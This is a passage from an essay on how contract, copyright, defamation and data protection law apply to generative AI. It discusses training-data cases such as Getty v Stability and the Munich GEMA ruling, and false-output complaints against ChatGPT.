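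These rules mostly protect consumers, so a small company that builds its product on a large provider's model may have little protection. Article 28a of the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act would have restricted unfair terms that a provider of general-purpose AI imposed on a small business or start-up, but the final Act left it out. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, restricts unfair terms that one business imposes on another, but only where they concern data. It could help a start-up if a provider claimed excessive rights over the start-up's data, but probably not if the provider made the start-up pay for an infringing output.

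## Can existing law govern training data and false outputs?

The terms of an AI service bind only the provider and its users. A photographer whose pictures a company copied for training has no contract with that company, and neither does a man whom a chatbot falsely calls a murderer, so both have to rely on the general law. Edwards and Gabriele Cifrodelli, one of her co-authors on the terms study, have written about copying for training. Edwards and the computer scientist Reuben Binns have written about false outputs.

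### Edwards and Cifrodelli on training data

*Copyright and Generative AI*, a July 2024 Wolters Kluwer blog post by Edwards and Cifrodelli, is mostly about the terms study, but it also takes a position on training. Creative industries complained that AI companies had taken their work without consent and used it to replace them. The companies answered that this use was part of the "social contract" of the internet, a claim Edwards and Cifrodelli found remarkable. They expected the lawsuits to take years and thought the outcomes might differ between countries, because fair use, the flexible American defence that excuses some copying, is much wider than anything in EU law.

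Their main objection was to clauses that make the user carry the risk of an infringing output. They argued that this risk comes "near exclusively" from the training data, which the provider gathers and often keeps secret, so such a clause seemed to them "the essence of an unfair term". Courts in several countries have since decided cases that test these claims.

### Copies made in training and copies in the model

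To train a model, a developer normally downloads works, stores them in a dataset and runs them through the model. This involves copying in the ordinary sense, which requires permission or a legal exception in the country where it happens. Whether the file of weights that training produces also contains copies is a separate question. A model cannot reproduce most of the works it was trained on, but it can memorise some so well that a prompt can make it output them almost word for word.

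Whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on matters because developers can choose where to train. If the only copies are those made during training, a company can train in a country with permissive law and sell the model everywhere else. If the model itself contains copies, copyright owners can object wherever the company offers it.

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London, alleging that the company had scraped millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. Joanna Smith, the judge in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), recorded that Getty dropped its training claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It dropped its claim about infringing outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. It also dropped a database claim that depended on the other two. At a later High Court hearing, *Getty Images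 (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, Smith had the order record that Getty had abandoned these claims, so that nobody could suggest she had ruled on them.

Getty's remaining, narrower claim was that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy". UK law forbids a business from importing or distributing an infringing copy if the business has reason to know that it is one. An article made abroad can count if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Smith accepted that an AI model could in principle be an "article", as the law firm CMS explains, but she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not contain any of Getty's works, and Getty had not alleged that it did.

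Smith gave Getty permission to appeal. Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy. Smith thought this point could have "far-reaching ramifications for AI models", Tobitt (2025) reports in Press Gazette. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previewed the Court of Appeal hearing in November 2026. If Getty wins, companies that distribute their models in Britain will no longer be able to safely avoid UK copyright by training abroad. A company that keeps its model on foreign servers might still avoid it.

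### The Munich rulings

A week after the Getty judgment, the Munich Regional Court found against OpenAI. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had sued over the lyrics of nine well-known songs that ChatGPT had reproduced in reply to simple prompts. The court concluded that the model's weights contained the lyrics and that this was copying. OpenAI relied on the EU's text and data mining exception, which lets people copy works for computational analysis without the owner's permission. The court held that the exception covers the copies needed for the analysis, but not copies retained in the model.

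The same court ruled against the music generator Suno in 2026. *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the journalists' union newsletter The Freelance, reports that the judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which still copies a recording even though it loses some of the detail. Suno had trained in the United States, so the court wrote 30 pages on American fair use before finding that the training also infringed. It objected in particular to Suno bypassing YouTube's download restrictions to obtain the songs.

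The German ruling is easier to reconcile with the Getty ruling than The Freelance suggests when it writes that the two directly contradict each other. The German judges had evidence that the model reproduced songs, while both sides in the Getty case agreed that Stable Diffusion stored no photographs. An English court with the German evidence might well find copies in a model too.

### The provider or the user?

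Both courts held the provider, not the user, responsible for the outputs. Some versions of Stable Diffusion produced pictures with Getty's watermarks on them, and Stability blamed the people who wrote the prompts. Smith held Stability responsible because it controlled the training data and could have kept watermarked pictures out. OpenAI made a similar argument in Munich and lost because the prompts were simple and the lyrics came from the model.

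These rulings support Edwards and Cifrodelli's view of who should carry the risk, with some limits. The watermark ruling was about trade marks, and CMS describes the examples as isolated and historic, but Smith refused Stability permission to appeal that finding, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. A court might also treat a user who worked hard to extract a song differently from one who simply asked for it. Even when a provider loses to a copyright owner, an indemnity like the one in the dragon example could still make the user pay.

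Edwards and Cifrodelli had little hope for the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, because they thought AI companies had already co-opted the drafting. The final code, published in July 2025, was somewhat better than they feared. Companies that sign it promise technical safeguards against infringing outputs. But they also promise that their terms will prohibit infringing uses, so the code endorses at least one of the clauses already familiar from AI companies' terms.

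### Europe's first case, and American fair use

*Like Company v Google* is the first generative AI case before the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, which runs Hungarian websites, complains about Google's chatbot Gemini using its articles in answers from June 2023 to May 2024 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). Maciej Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the Court not to answer the questions about training. There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on these articles. Like Company also relied on a right that covers only "online use" of press publications, and Szpunar does not consider training an online use.

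He addressed the training questions anyway, though provisionally. In his view, training involves copying, but the mining exception covers it. On this reading, EU law would allow a company to train on works it could lawfully access unless the copyright owners had opted out of commercial mining. This view need not conflict with the Munich rulings, in which the judges objected to songs staying in the model.

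His advice about answers is less favourable to Google. Gemini can look up web pages while answering a question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, explains that Google could infringe if an answer lets readers skip the article, or if the system scrapes past a paywall. The facts in an article remain free for anyone to use.

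An answer like this can infringe even if the article was never in the training data, so "near exclusively" was too strong. But Edwards and Cifrodelli's conclusion about users still holds, because the provider also decides how its system finds and uses web pages.

The Opinion does not bind the Court, which has not yet ruled. Eleonora Rosati, a copyright professor whose work Szpunar cites, notes in Stockholm University's *When AI builds on others' works* (2026) that he cautions against drawing overly broad conclusions from his Opinion. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* had already warned that a rash decision could push Europe towards licensing deals that benefit large foreign companies without solving the problem of paying creators.

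Fair use has protected AI companies less than Edwards and Cifrodelli's comparison implied. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books in training, although one of them held that Anthropic's library of pirated copies was not fair use. In September 2026, a federal appeals court rejected Ross Intelligence's fair use defense in a case brought by Thomson Reuters, as Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) reports. Ross had copied legal summaries to build a search tool that competed with Thomson Reuters's own, so the ruling is weaker guidance for chatbots. Edwards and Cifrodelli were right to expect different outcomes, but American courts have also differed among themselves, depending on what a company built and how it got the works.

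### The UK's abandoned opt-out

UK law has a copyright exception for text and data mining, but only for non-commercial research. In December 2024, the government proposed a broader exception, close to the EU's, that would let AI companies train on works unless the owners opted out. The proposal would also have required the companies to be more open about what they used.

CREATe's *Copyright and AI* (2025), a response to the consultation, opposed this. Cifrodelli co-wrote it, but Edwards did not. It argued that opt-outs are hard to implement technically, raise costs and make it harder for new companies to enter the market. A photographer can put a machine-readable refusal on her own website, for instance, but not on every copy of her pictures elsewhere.

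CREATe preferred to keep permission as the default but exempt all research, commercial or not, until a product reaches the market. Developers would then have to disclose what they had used and pay for licences. Authors and performers would get a legal right to a share of the licence fees, because CREATe had found that money from existing deals with publishers was not reaching them transparently. The journal version, *Copyright and AI in the UK*, calls the government's approach a "missed opportunity".

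Most of the consultation's 11,520 responses rejected the proposal. Many came from creative workers using template letters, so the total is a poor measure of public opinion. Some AI developers and researchers also disliked the proposal, because other countries had looser rules. In March 2026, the UK Government announced that the opt-out was no longer its preferred option, and that it would not change copyright law until it was confident reform would work. It plans to gather more evidence and develop best practice on transparency with the industry.

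Creators therefore keep a strong legal right against commercial training in the UK, but it protects them much less in practice, since the government expects most training to happen in the most permissive countries. CREATe's plan would have the same problem unless its duties also applied to models trained abroad. For now, Getty's appeal could help British photographers more than anything the government has proposed.

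### Libel and false statements

Binns and Edwards (2024), in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, ask how the law can help people when a model produces something false or harmful about them. They consider libel a possible remedy but not an ideal one. Libel law differs from country to country and focuses on damages for past harm instead of preventing further false statements.

A defamation claimant in the UK has to prove that the statement was published, that it refers to them, and that it seriously harmed their reputation, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025). The company behind a chatbot can in principle be a publisher. Serious harm is the difficult part, because a chatbot usually gives its answer to one person in private. The victim may never hear of it, and if they do, they may struggle to show that anyone believed it. In the US, public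 figures must also prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, a test that suits a newspaper editor much better than a company that never saw the statement.

Binns and Edwards wrote while one such case was pending. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit about gun rights. The answer falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host unconnected to the lawsuit, as accused of embezzlement. Riehl had the real complaint, soon found that the claim was false and did not publish it. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

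OpenAI won the case in May 2025. The court gave considerable weight to OpenAI's warnings, in the terms and in the product itself, that ChatGPT could produce false information. It held that a reasonable reader in these circumstances would not have taken the answer as a statement of fact. Walters also failed to show that OpenAI was at fault, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual loss.

Warnings that OpenAI wrote for its users helped it defeat a claim by Walters, who had never agreed to its terms. This goes further than what Edwards and her colleagues found in the contracts, where providers shifted risk to their own customers. But the ruling came from a state trial court, and the facts were unusually favourable to OpenAI. If Riehl had believed the answer and an employer had then dropped Walters, the warnings would have been a weaker defence. In England, Walters would probably have lost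 because he could not show serious harm, regardless of the warnings.

### Erasure and correction

Binns and Edwards think data protection law may offer more meaningful protection than libel law. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people the right to have it corrected or, in some circumstances, erased. False information about an identifiable person is still personal data. The person does not have to prove serious harm to their reputation, and can complain to a regulator without paying for a lawsuit. The regulator can order the company to change its practices, whereas a libel court would mostly award money.

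Complying is difficult in practice because nobody can simply look up a false sentence in a model and delete it. Binns and Edwards discuss several technical ways to comply, and treat their feasibility as still under research.

**Filters** block certain prompts or answers. They are quick to add, but they leave the model unchanged, and users may get round them with a nickname or a description. They can also block too much, since blocking a name affects everyone who shares it and removes true information along with false. In late 2024, ChatGPT would not produce the name "David Mayer", and the blog Information Rights and Wrongs gave erasure requests as the probable reason. It also raised the question, partly in jest, of whether a model would begin to fail if enough people made such requests.

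**Unlearning** tries to remove the influence of particular training data. Retraining the model without that data is certain to work, but it is far too expensive to do for each complaint. Cheaper methods adjust the existing model to make it less likely to produce the information, but the information may reappear when someone words the question differently.

Editing a model changes the weights that seem to produce a particular claim. An edit can correct someone's date of birth but leave the model still giving the wrong age, or it can unintentionally change the model's answers on other subjects.

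Unlearning is especially hard to apply to invented claims. A developer can look for an old newspaper article that a model repeats, but when the model makes up a crime by combining unrelated patterns, no single document is the source and there may be nothing to remove. A filter or an edit is then more useful, though neither is reliable.

### The noyb complaints

The Austrian privacy group noyb has filed complaints that show both problems. The first, from April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. By noyb's account, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers about the person only by also blocking other information about them. This remedy was closer to erasure than to the correction the complainant had a right to.

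The second complaint, in March 2025, concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, and mixed this with correct details such as his home town. Later versions of ChatGPT searched the web and no longer gave this answer, but noyb objected that the false information might remain in the model.

noyb rejected the idea that a disclaimer excuses inaccurate data, so the warnings that helped OpenAI in Georgia may count for less under the GDPR. OpenAI has a possible reply, because the GDPR judges accuracy in light of the purpose for which a company uses the data. It could argue that a tool for drafting text need not be as accurate as a credit register. That would be hard to maintain for a product that people use to look things up. The complaints are allegations, though, and a regulator could read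 the law differently from noyb.

### Beyond individual complaints

Even a perfect right to correction would help only people who had found the false statement. Holmen found his by asking a chatbot about himself. Someone who never checks will not know what false information a landlord or an employer has got from a chatbot. Checking properly would mean testing every model and doing so again after each update, so people with money and time will protect themselves better than others.

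Binns and Edwards therefore end by suggesting a more "environmental" approach, which would protect the "infosphere", meaning the information that everyone shares. The comparison with pollution is a good one, since a legislator would limit a factory's emissions rather than rely on each neighbour to sue over dirty air. But Binns and Edwards only hint at what this would mean for AI. A legislator would still have to decide how many false statements about people are too many, how to measure them, and whether a company that meets the standard still owes anything to the person it harmed.

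The EU already has one rule for the whole environment, which is to label AI text, but Edwards has little faith in it. In her 2026 post for CREATe, she predicted that ordinary people would accept automatic labels while unscrupulous people evaded them. A label would not have helped Holmen much, since he already knew the answer came from ChatGPT.
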